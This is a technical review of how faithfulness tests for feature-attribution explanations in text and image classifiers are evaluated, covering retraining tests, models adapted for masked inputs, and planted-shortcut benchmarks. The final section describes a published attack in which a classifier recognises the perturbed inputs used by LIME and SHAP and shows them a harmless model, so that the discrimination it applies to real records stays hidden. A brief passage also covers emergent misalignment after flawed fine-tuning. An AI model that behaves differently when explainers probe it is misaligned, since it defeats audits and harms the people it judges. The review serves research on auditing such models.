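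The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete images.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (Remove And Debias), makes the mask harder to detect. It fills each gap with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. They compared how different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods. With a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The new filling also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and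 from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Skipping it reduced the time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Agreement between two tests is reassuring only if they don't share a fault, and the choice of which tokens to remove may leak the label even when the gaps are invisible. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this for text, using the sets of tokens that an explanation keeps. The experimenters picked tokens from long film reviews by how strongly each is associated with the predicted label, without running the model on any altered text. Sets of 10 to 100 such tokens passed EVAL-X, a test meant to catch explanations that encode the label.

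### A better score with no information about the model

Leakage makes good methods look bad, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) describes the opposite fault, in which a method's score improves although its output contains less information about the model. The paper starts from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without consulting the model or the data therefore cannot increase the information it contains about the model.

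They prove with a two-feature example that the ROAR score can still improve. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the correct label be X1. The attribution map gives the two features scores of either (2, 1), which marks X1 as more important, or (1, 2), which marks X2, depending on the model and the method. ROAR removes the feature with the higher score and trains a new model on the other.

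If we now replace the first score in the map with the sum of the two scores, and the second with that sum minus 0.5, the result is always (3, 2.5), because both (2, 1) and (1, 2) add up to 3. The processed map is the same whatever the model does, so it contains no information about the model.

| Original map | Accuracy after retraining, original map | Accuracy after retraining, processed map |
|---|---|---|
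| (2, 1) | X1 removed: 50% | X1 removed: 50% |
| (1, 2) | X2 removed: 100% | X1 removed: 50% |

If the two original maps are equally common, the average accuracy is 75% with the original maps and 50% with the processed map. Lower accuracy is better in ROAR. The processed map scores better because it always removes the feature that determines the label, even though it contains no information about the model.

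How damaging this is depends on why the map was (1, 2). If the model really relied on X2, the map was correct and ROAR penalised it unfairly, but such a model would be right only half the time, and few people would bother to explain it. If the model relied on X1 and the attribution method made a mistake, the penalty was fair. The score is the same in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to distinguish a bad explanation from a correct explanation of a bad model.

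Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real images. They smoothed attribution maps with either a Gaussian blur or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score nearby. The experiment covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates, for 81 comparisons. Max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 of them and Gaussian blur in 76. The effect persisted with ROAD, which leaves less visible gaps: max-pooling improved the score in 76 comparisons and Gaussian blur in 78.

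These improvements may be real. The theorem concerns the amount of information in a map, which doesn't determine how well the map ranks the pixels. Reversing a correct ranking, for instance, loses no information but makes the ranking as wrong as possible. Smoothing a noisy map loses some information but may bring the ranking closer to what the model used.

A second experiment is harder to explain away. Song and colleagues removed pixels from bird photographs without using a model to choose them. They removed either pixels scattered at random or a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area.

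| Share removed | Accuracy with scattered pixels (%) | Accuracy with one rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

The rectangle does far better by ROAR's standard because it can hide a whole bird's head, while scattered pixels leave every part of the bird partly visible. Across attribution methods, too, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, so part of their success may come from the shape of what they remove. Random rectangles would have been a stricter baseline than scattered pixels and an edge filter, the only ones Hooker and colleagues used.

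### Negative scores and keeping the top features

ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with negative scores, which count against the predicted label, remain in the input. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, and argue that it is a major reason why respectable methods do worse than random choice.

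Handwritten digits show the same process that made "bad" a sign of a positive review. The upright stroke in a 7 also looks like a 1, so it may get a negative score when the model classifies a 7. ROAR removes the horizontal bar from the 7 and leaves the stroke. In a 1, the stroke has a positive score, so ROAR removes it. The stroke originally fit either digit, but in the altered data it always indicates a 7, and the new model learns this easily. Cai and colleagues prove that features of this kind become more informative after removal.

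A feature can have a negative score even if it supports the correct answer, because a label's softmax probability also depends on the other labels' logits. Suppose two labels start with equal logits, and a feature adds 1 to the correct label's logit and 2 to the other's. The correct label's logit rises, but its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

One solution is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. This fits an earlier finding by Hooker and colleagues that squaring alone made the scores of the basic methods slightly better than random. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test. In keep-and-retrain, the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring features, removes the rest and trains a new model, so higher accuracy is better. The table compares the two tests with 90% of the pixels removed.

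| Dataset and test | Random (%) | Gradients (%) | SmoothGrad (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, remove top (lower is better) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| Digits, keep top (higher is better) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, remove top | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, keep top | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |

All three methods do worse than random choice when the experimenter removes the top pixels, and better when the experimenter keeps only those pixels. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keep-and-retrain, but dismissed it because it barely distinguished the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison combined methods that give signed scores with methods that give unsigned ones, which made ROAR seem better at distinguishing methods than it is.

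They count it in favour of keep-and-retrain that integrated gradients comes first, as its theory predicts. This is a weak argument, because the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. A more serious problem is that, on the digits, keeping only the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked lowest gave an accuracy of 97.02%, nearly as high as keeping the 10% it ranked highest. Both sets beat random pixels by about 20 points. The likely reason is that the method's ranking depends on the predicted digit, so the positions of the chosen pixels reveal the digit at both ends of the ranking. This leak counts against a method in ROAR but in its favour in keep-and-retrain, which makes a good keep-and-retrain result less convincing.

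Cai and colleagues also propose briefly training the original model further instead of fully retraining it. The fastest version adjusts only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, and is about 100 times faster. This keeps the test closer to the model that the scores were meant to explain, but the model also adapts less to the gaps. On CIFAR-10, with a random tenth of the pixels left, accuracy was 63.34% after full retraining, 42.17% after adjusting the whole network briefly and 19.12% after adjusting only the last layer. Guessing would give 10%, so adjusting only the last layer probably brings back much of the original problem of unfamiliar input.

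### What a retrained model can say about the first one

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained models rather than the model being explained. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanations of image classifiers, says that erasure measures one particular model, while a series of retrained models indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. In Chen and colleagues' terms, ROAR's result is true to the data but perhaps not to the model.

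Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model as well. This is a good answer when the drop is large. If the original model was 77% accurate and a retrained model reaches only 10% without certain pixels, the remaining pixels evidently cannot support 77% accuracy, so the original model must have used some of the removed ones. The argument assumes that the retrained model learns most of what the remaining pixels offer, which is reasonable when the architecture and training are the same. Leakage does not weaken the argument, because leakage raises accuracy. But the conclusion applies to a large set of pixels over a whole dataset, and does not identify which of those pixels mattered or what mattered in a single image.

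When accuracy does not drop, the reply fails. Hooker and colleagues allow for two explanations, an uninformative feature and a redundant one, and say that in the first case the model did not use the feature. A model can in fact depend on a feature that carries no information about the label. Take an invented example with three features, where z again decides the label and η is random noise that is ten times as strong:

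x1 = z/10 + η

x2 = z/10 + 2η

x3 = η

A model that computes x1 − x3 gets exactly z/10 and is always right. If the experimenter sets x3 to its average of 0, the model computes z/10 + η instead, which has the correct sign only about 53% of the time. A new model trained on x1 and x2 can compute 2 · x1 − x2, which is also z/10, and is always right again. By ROAR's standard, x3 is therefore unimportant. This is a fair description of the data, since x3 alone carries no information about the label, but the first model needs x3 to predict accurately.

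The 16-feature problem has the same structure. All its features contain the noise η, and the best linear model uses the 12 "uninformative" ones to cancel it. The quick drop in accuracy without retraining therefore correctly reflected, at least in part, what that model relied on, although Hooker and colleagues interpreted it as an error of the older test.

Recursive ROAR moves even further from the original model, since from the second round on it scores the tokens with a retrained model. Madsen and colleagues state that their test evaluates an architecture on a task and cannot judge explanations of one particular trained model. That may be enough for someone choosing an attribution method to use with RoBERTa on film reviews, but not for someone who has to explain why a system already in use gave a certain answer.

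The objection does not apply when the question is about training itself, because the retrained model is then the one being studied. *TAME* (2026) looks for the tokens responsible for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on flawed answers in one field, here medicine, starts to behave badly in others. It scored the tokens in the flawed answers, left the top 40% out of the training signal and trained the model again. The tokens stayed in the input, so the model had no gaps to adapt to. For a Llama model, the rate of misaligned answers was 8.6% after training on all the tokens, 8.0% after leaving out a random 40% and 0.4% after leaving out the top 40%.

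### From pixels to tokens

Much of this evidence comes from photographs, and only some of it holds for text. The poor performance of basic attribution methods on photographs does not generally extend to text. In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, most combinations of model, method and dataset did better than random masking, though several were only slightly better or no better.

Redundancy matters for text too, but how much depends on the text's length. Pham and colleagues applied ROAR to a BERT classifier of short film reviews, SST-2. Its accuracy fell from 92.66% on complete texts to 74.59% when they deleted the 10% of tokens with the highest leave-one-out scores and retrained. At 30% it was about 67%, where guessing gives roughly 50%. By comparison, removing the top 10% of pixels by gradient from ImageNet images lowered the retrained network's accuracy by less than 4 points. A short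 review may contain only two or three words that express an opinion, whereas the long hospital records repeat much of their information and so are closer to photographs in their redundancy.

The same experiment compared leave-one-out with input marginalisation. Neither method had the advantage it gets when an unchanged model is tested with that method's own replacement. Leave-one-out did better at 10% (74.59% against 76.22%), and the other five comparisons showed no significant difference. One significant result in six is weak evidence that leave-one-out is better, but there was no sign that BERT's more natural sentences made the scores more faithful.

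Leakage carries over fully, as the examples of "bad" and the film reviews show. A mask symbol makes it worse by showing where every token was removed. Deletion hides the positions, but the new model can still learn from which words are left. Madsen and colleagues point out that leakage in a removal test can only make a method look less faithful than it is. A method that clearly beats random masking therefore does so despite the leakage.

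The sign issue probably applies here too. On SNLI with the recurrent network, only input times gradient and integrated gradients did worse than random, and they are the only two methods that can give a token a negative score. However, they also did best on SST, so the sign cannot be the whole explanation.

Song and colleagues tested only images, so it is unclear whether the preference for smooth masks has a counterpart in text. A method that removes whole phrases might have an advantage over one that removes scattered words, and removing random phrases of the same length would be the natural control. ROAD's way of filling gaps has no direct equivalent in text, because the average of two neighbouring words is not a word. The closest substitute is to have BERT predict the missing token, but BERT often restores the original.

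The greatest obstacle to retraining current language models is the compute it requires. With eight datasets, five random seeds and about ten masking levels for each method, Madsen and colleagues had to fine-tune a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa well over a thousand times. They considered larger models such as T5 difficult to test in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still rates ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but notes that people have used it only at small scale. Fine-tuning one model once on randomly masked text, then explaining and testing that same model, takes much less compute and avoids switching models.

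## Models trained or calibrated for missing tokens

An experimenter can prepare a model for gaps either by training it on incomplete texts or by correcting its outputs afterwards.

### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues proposed training of this sort in 2021 under the name counterfactual training. It doubles each training batch by adding a damaged copy of every text:

1. Choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
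2. Pick that many tokens at random and replace all the others.
3. Train on the complete text and the damaged copy together, with the same label for both.

Because tokens are removed at random, a model cannot infer the label from the pattern of gaps, unlike in ROAR. The label may no longer fit the remaining text, for example when "not" is removed from "not good". Hase and colleagues reply that the best a model can do with such a text is give a probability that reflects the remaining evidence, and that the training rewards this.

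This training lowered accuracy on complete texts only slightly, by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The worst dataset lost 1.46 points and the best gained 0.06. In a separate test, BERT models trained this way on SNLI were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones when random tokens were missing. The choice of replacement also mattered much less. The only significant difference left was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero vectors when 80% of the tokens were removed.

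The training greatly changed the explanation scores. The table gives SNLI results in percentage points. The Anchors method looks for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. Random search tries up to 1,000 random sets of tokens and keeps the best-scoring one. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and improves each by swapping tokens in and out.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, trained model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, trained model |
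|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

The −1.54 means the ordinary model was on average slightly more confident on the fragments random search found than on the full text. The shortest fragments had only two of the roughly 25 tokens in an SNLI input. After counterfactual training, the model was 15.38 points less confident on the best fragments than on the full text.

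The second score looks worse but probably reflects the evidence in the text better. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to one sentence contradicting another, and someone erases everything except "man" and "man". Nobody could tell from those two words which of the three labels is right, so the model's confidence should drop to around 33%, which gives a sufficiency of 62 points. If an ordinary model's confidence rises to 97%, the sufficiency is −2, and the two words appear to explain the prediction perfectly. Hase and colleagues argue more generally that when the altered inputs are unfamiliar, it is easier to find a fragment that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

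The ranking of the methods also changed. Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME in the ordinary model but worse sufficiency in the one trained for missing tokens. SNLI is the most extreme case, though. For random search on the other datasets, sufficiency changed by less than 5 points, but comprehensiveness fell on all of them, by up to 24.16 points on BoolQ.

### What the training does to redundant tokens

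A less welcome possibility is that comprehensiveness falls because the model has learned to compensate for missing tokens. Suppose two tokens always occur together and an ordinary model uses only the first. Masking the first token changes the output, so its leave-one-out score is high. Training with tokens randomly missing rewards the model for using the second token whenever the first is absent. When both are present, the trained model may still use only the first, but masking that token now barely changes the output, so its score falls to about zero.

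The difference between marginal and conditional replacement also applies here. A model trained on randomly masked texts with their original labels learns to estimate the probability of each label given the remaining tokens, which is also what conditional replacement is meant to estimate. Masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model, but redundancy can hide a token's role more thoroughly than it did before this training.

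Training a model to handle missing tokens also does not settle whether it used a particular token. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from Nicola De Cao and others, in which a model decides whether a list of digits has more 8s than 1s. Keeping only a single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", so that digit scores very well on sufficiency, even though the model counted all the digits. Hase and colleagues respond that the search worked properly but had the wrong objective. They are correct, and the same problem applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency in any model, however well it handles missing tokens.

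The training also does not match leave-one-out tests, which keep nearly all of the text. Hase and colleagues trained the model only on complete texts and on damaged copies that keep at most half of the text. The model may still handle inputs between these two kinds well.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues' 2024 design closes that gap with masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch complete. For each text in the other half, the experimenter draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The model therefore trains on texts with any number of masked tokens, from one to all.

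They tried this on 16 classification datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall overall, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to converge on two of the bAbI puzzles. They also tested the models on texts with every token masked. Only the length is left in such texts, so a model should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, while models with masked fine-tuning reached that level.

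For partly masked texts nobody knows the right accuracy, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF, which compares activations inside the network:

1. Run the model on randomly masked validation texts. For each internal dimension of each layer, record the largest value at any token position.
2. Do the same for a test text, masked according to some attribution method.
3. For each dimension, compute how rarely the validation texts gave a value as extreme as the test text's. This is a p-value, p = min(P(Z ≤ z), 1 − P(Z ≤ z)), where z is the test value and Z a validation value.
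4. Combine the p-values across dimensions, layers and texts, with corrections for the large number of comparisons.

A combined value below 0.05 marks the masked texts as out-of-distribution. Only masked fine-tuning consistently kept the value above 0.05. One exception was bAbI-2 with every token masked, which failed the test even though the model's accuracy was as expected. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of fully masked texts in the validation sample.

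This check is more careful than those in earlier studies, but a pass is weak evidence. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The test also does not measure whether the model's answers make sense, so the accuracy check is needed too. A model that responded to every masked text with the same nonsense could pass, because its activations on new masked texts would resemble those on old ones.

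After preparing the model, they repeated the rounds of masking and rescoring from Recursive ROAR without retraining. The table gives RACU as a percentage, where 0 means no better than random masking. "Unsigned" methods rank tokens only by the size of their scores, while "signed" methods separate tokens that support the label from tokens that count against it.

| Attribution method | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
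|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search, signed | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Scores can exceed 100 because a signed method can remove the evidence for a label and leave the evidence against it. The model then picks the wrong label more often than it would with no text, which RACU's scale does not account for.

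Every method that appears in both designs did better with masked fine-tuning than with Recursive ROAR. Leakage may explain part of this, since it lowers the scores in Recursive ROAR and cannot occur without retraining. But the two designs use different models, so the comparison is rough.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out and beam search are the most faithful methods because the model now supports masking. But the test favours both methods, because it evaluates them by masking tokens, which is also how they produce their scores. Pham and colleagues found the same advantage when a test uses a method's own replacement. Beam search also optimises the test score directly. Madsen and colleagues do not compare the results with those from an ordinary model, because they regard the test as invalid there. They therefore argue, but do not show, that masked fine-tuning made leave-one-out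 more faithful.

### F-Fidelity

Even a model that has met gaps may not have met gaps as large as a test produces. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, deal with this by setting one limit for both stages. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to a share β of the features removed at random, and never remove more than that share in the test. If an explanation marks s of n tokens as important, they remove a random fraction of those s tokens:

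α = min(α₀, β · n / s)

where α₀ is the fraction they would otherwise remove. Take a text of 100 tokens with 40 marked as important, α₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Without the limit they would remove 20 tokens. With it, α is 0.25 and they remove 10. They average the loss of accuracy over such random removals.

Testing F-Fidelity required explanations whose order of quality was known. Mixing increasing amounts of random noise into a reasonable explanation gave six versions, from intact to pure noise. A good measure should rank them in that order. The rank correlation is −1 for the correct order and 1 for the reverse. On one set of photographs, ROAR scored 0.99, an unchanged model 0.81 and F-Fidelity −0.60.

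The problem almost disappeared on text. For a recurrent network on SST-2 film reviews, the unchanged model scored −1.00 and F-Fidelity scored −0.99. Zheng and colleagues infer that text models tolerate missing tokens well. They recommend the simpler measure for many text tasks, but suggest first checking how fast a model's accuracy falls as more tokens are masked.

The two experiments test different things, so this result need not contradict the large shifts on SNLI. Ranking six increasingly noisy versions of one explanation is easy, and a measure can do it correctly even when its scores are far too high or too low. Anchors and LIME swapped places on SNLI because they are different methods that fail in different ways. The model may not need special training if the goal is only to detect a badly degraded explanation, but the ranking result gives little assurance that an untrained model can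 show how much a single word mattered.

### A linear correction to the outputs

All three designs change the model's weights, which is impossible for a model that people can reach only through a company's interface. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the vector z of logits for a masked input and computes new logits

z′ = W · z + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. With m possible answers, this takes m² + m numbers, so 20 for a question with four options. They fit W and b on pairs of complete and masked inputs. Let c be the model's own answer to the complete input. The loss for one pair is

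−z′_c + ln Σ_k exp(z′_k)

which is small when the corrected logits favour c. The first term is linear in W and b. The second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a convex function, and it stays convex when its inputs are linear in W and b. The average over all pairs is therefore convex too, so it has no local minimum that is worse than the global one, and ordinary gradient descent will not get stuck. The optimum is not unique, since adding the same number to every entry of b leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is also an optimum for this loss alone, and not for missingness bias or for the quality of explanations.

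Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate, because the bias grows as more of the input is masked. Fitting took at most five seconds in their timing runs.

Retraining hardly helped on the medical questions, where the correction removed most of the bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on texts with about half the words masked, the bias was 0.170 on MedQA, compared with 0.161 without treatment, and 0.152 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.189 without treatment. Deleting the words instead of masking them helped on only one of the two datasets. On brain scans, however, retraining did best, with a bias of only 0.0007.

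The comparison favours MCal because MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate, while the retrained model had to handle all rates at once. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining, and on tabular data, training for longer sometimes put retraining ahead. The measure may also be unfair to a retrained model, since it counts falling back on the most common answer as bias even when that is sensible.

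### Whether the bias is superficial

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the model's outputs rather than a deep flaw in its representations. This must be partly right, because if masking made the model give two inputs the same logits, no choice of W and b could separate them. Where a linear correction restores the right answers, the logits still contained the information needed to produce them.

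But restoring the right frequencies is much easier than restoring the right answers. In the earlier example, masking cut the positive verdicts on 100 film reviews from 50 to 20. A correction that turns any 30 of the negative verdicts positive brings the bias to zero, even if it picks the wrong 30. Accuracy is the better test, but the evidence on it is less clear. Sridhar and colleagues describe the corrected models as comparable in accuracy in one place and as better at every masking rate in another. It is fair to call the skew in the totals "superficial", but this is not yet established for the answers to individual questions. Sridhar and colleagues also allow that some kinds of model may be harder to correct.

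An output correction can also hide a real dependence. The loss treats every departure from the original answer as an error, whether it came from the strangeness of the gaps or from the loss of evidence that the model needed. Imagine that every review on a website carries the word "Verified", and that this word adds 2 to the classifier's lead for "positive". No other word matters in this example. An experimenter masks half of the words at random, so "Verified" is missing half of the time and the average loss is 1. Suppose the correction adds 1 to the lead of every masked text:

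| Masked text | Fall in the lead, uncorrected | Fall in the lead, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified" is missing | 2 | 1 |
| "Verified" is still there | 0 | −1 |

The correction halves the apparent effect of removing the word and makes removing the others appear to have an effect when it has none. The difference between the rows is still 2, so a comparison with random tokens would recover the true effect, but the raw score would not. With more than two possible answers, W can also mix the logits and change the ranking of the tokens.

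The same objection weakens the evidence that MCal improves explanations. On brain scans, the correction lowered sufficiency for both LIME and SHAP, which Sridhar and colleagues count as an improvement. It also lowered comprehensiveness, which they count as robustness, although by the usual standard lower comprehensiveness means a worse explanation. A correction fitted to keep the model's answer the same after masking would be expected to lower both scores, even if LIME and SHAP ranked the features no better than before.

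In a case study with GPT-4o-mini, the correction raised the importance of "hematuria" and lowered that of "suprapubic" in a question about drug side effects. "Hematuria" is the better medical clue, but the model may have relied on "suprapubic". Sridhar and colleagues call for further tests of faithfulness.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner's *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* independently supports the broader concern. It found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. This is a problem with the models' confidence, which can be wrong even when they give each answer as often as they should.

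### The deployed model or an adapted one

Basu and Chakraborty, whose ICE method compares an explanation with random token sets, object that F-Fidelity's fine-tuning shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, while an auditor needs to know about the model people actually use. Fine-tuning also takes hours for each dataset, while ICE takes minutes.

This argument is strong when the system is already in use. A fine-tuned copy can agree with the original on complete texts but rely on different words. For example, extra training by Feng and colleagues doubled the length of reduced questions but hardly changed accuracy. If a bank has used a model to refuse a loan, explaining a more robust copy of that model does not tell the applicant why the loan was refused.

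One argument for adapting models to missing tokens is that deployed models rarely receive inputs like those in these tests. ICE itself removes most of each text, and changing the replacement reversed its result for one Llama model. Testing an unmodified model therefore does not necessarily show how it normally behaves. Hase and colleagues add that it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models for their better scores if those scores are better only because of how the models happen to react to missing tokens.

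Madsen and colleagues propose deploying the adapted model, so that the model tested is the model in use. The losses in accuracy have been small enough to make this practical. However, developers must decide to do this before release, and the adapted model may use backup words more readily than an ordinary one would. For a system already in use, it is safer to test the original with several replacements and use an adapted copy as a secondary check. If the two disagree about a word, the scores alone are not enough to determine whether the cause is the original's reaction to the missing token or a real difference between the models.

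Most of this work concerns classifiers, and the training methods that Hase et al. and Madsen et al. tested relied on models whose earlier training already included a mask symbol. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, MCal's matrix W would have 2.5 billion entries unless it is restricted to its diagonal. For models that generate text, Madsen et al. suggest masking random input tokens while training the model to predict the next token. They also mention telling an instruction-tuned model that a marker such as "[REDACTED]" stands for hidden words. This would not change the deployed weights, but an experimenter would still have to check that the model treats the marker as missing text and not as a clue.

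## Tests on models whose important tokens are known

Even when a model has been prepared to handle missing tokens, experimenters have no independent record of which tokens it used. Some researchers therefore arrange the data or the model so that certain tokens must decide the output, then check whether those tokens receive high importance scores.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented tokens such as #0 and #1 that appear nowhere in the original data. They inserted these tokens at random positions in copies of real texts and let them set the label, whatever the text itself said. They used three rules:

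- Single token: #0 or #1 determines the label on its own.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that a special token alone would not mark a text as artificial.

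Two checks confirmed that the models relied on the planted tokens. On a test set in which every text had a shortcut, models trained on the mixed data averaged more than 99.9% accuracy. Models of the same design trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the other words in those texts did not predict the label. In some texts, the review happens to agree with the planted label, so a model could get the right answer from either the review or the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

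They scored each attribution method by its precision, the share of planted tokens among the top one or two in its ranking, depending on how many the rule uses. They also recorded the rank of the lowest-ranked planted token. If two planted tokens rank first and 26th, precision is 0.5 and the second measure is 26. The table gives precision on short film reviews (SST-2). "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector at each token.

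| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Recurrent, input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
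| Recurrent, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

LIME was the only method tested that erases tokens. It nearly always found a single planted token in either model, but did worse when the rule needed two. Gradient length was almost perfect for BERT, but found only about half of the tokens in two-token rules for the recurrent network. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

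LIME's results again depended on what replaced the removed tokens. The figures above use the unknown-word symbol. With BERT's mask symbol, precision on the token-in-context rule fell from 0.88 to 0.62, and deleting tokens was worse on average than using either symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask did worse because fine-tuning had included the unknown-word symbol but not the mask. Hase and colleagues had favoured the mask symbol for BERT, but they judged it by accuracy, not by whether the explanation was right.

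The study did not include leave-one-out, but its design would have favoured that method. Deleting #1 from an altered review restores the original review, which is the kind of text the model was trained on. Deleting "superb" from a real review leaves a gap, so a method could pass this test and still be unreliable for ordinary words.

### Datasets altered to force reliance

Planting a feature that agrees with the label doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it if the rest of the input also predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of an earlier dataset of dogs and birds. Its creators always paired each animal with the same type of background and treated the background as the correct attribution. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on this dataset, the model was also accurate when it could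 see only the animal.

They avoid this by first weakening the link between the original input and the label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the limit is 50%. They then alter each input to match its new label, for example by adding a watermark to the images in one class. A model that does clearly better than the limit must be using the alteration.

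The text experiment used beer reviews with random labels. Every article ("a", "an" or "the") became "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A recurrent classifier with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, with an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs. On images, SHAP did best of the five methods tested. Among models with over 95% accuracy, it placed 69% of its total attribution inside the altered area, which covered 40% of the image on average. The correct share would have been close to 100%.

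Zhou and colleagues did not try erasure on the beer reviews, which are an extreme case of redundancy. A review may contain eight articles that all give the same signal, so deleting one would probably leave the model's output almost unchanged.

A model can also rely on the absence of a watermark. If only positive images have one, an image without it must be negative. Attribution methods often detected the watermark better than its absence, and Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can more easily hide a watermark than create one. Erasing words likewise cannot reveal that a classifier called a review negative because the review contained no praise.

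### A classifier that recognises altered inputs

LIME and SHAP can miss the only feature a classifier uses, because they rely on the classifier's outputs for altered copies of an input. For a record in a table, LIME makes these copies by adding random noise to the values, while SHAP replaces some values with typical ones from the data.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that these copies look different from real records. They built a classifier e from two others:

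e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

The classifier f is fully discriminatory because it uses only race or, for loan applicants, gender. The classifier ψ uses one or two harmless features. A third model, trained on real records and altered copies, selects which of the two classifiers to apply.

The table gives the share of test records for which the sensitive attribute lost first place in the explanation.

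| Dataset | LIME, one harmless feature (%) | SHAP, one harmless feature (%) | SHAP, two harmless features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 100 | 84 | 67 |
| Communities and Crime | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| German Credit | 91 | 85 | – |

Under LIME, the sensitive attribute lost first place and came second or third only about as often as features the classifier never used, so its rank did not reveal that the classifier used it. For one defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the weight for the harmless feature went from 0 to 0.42.

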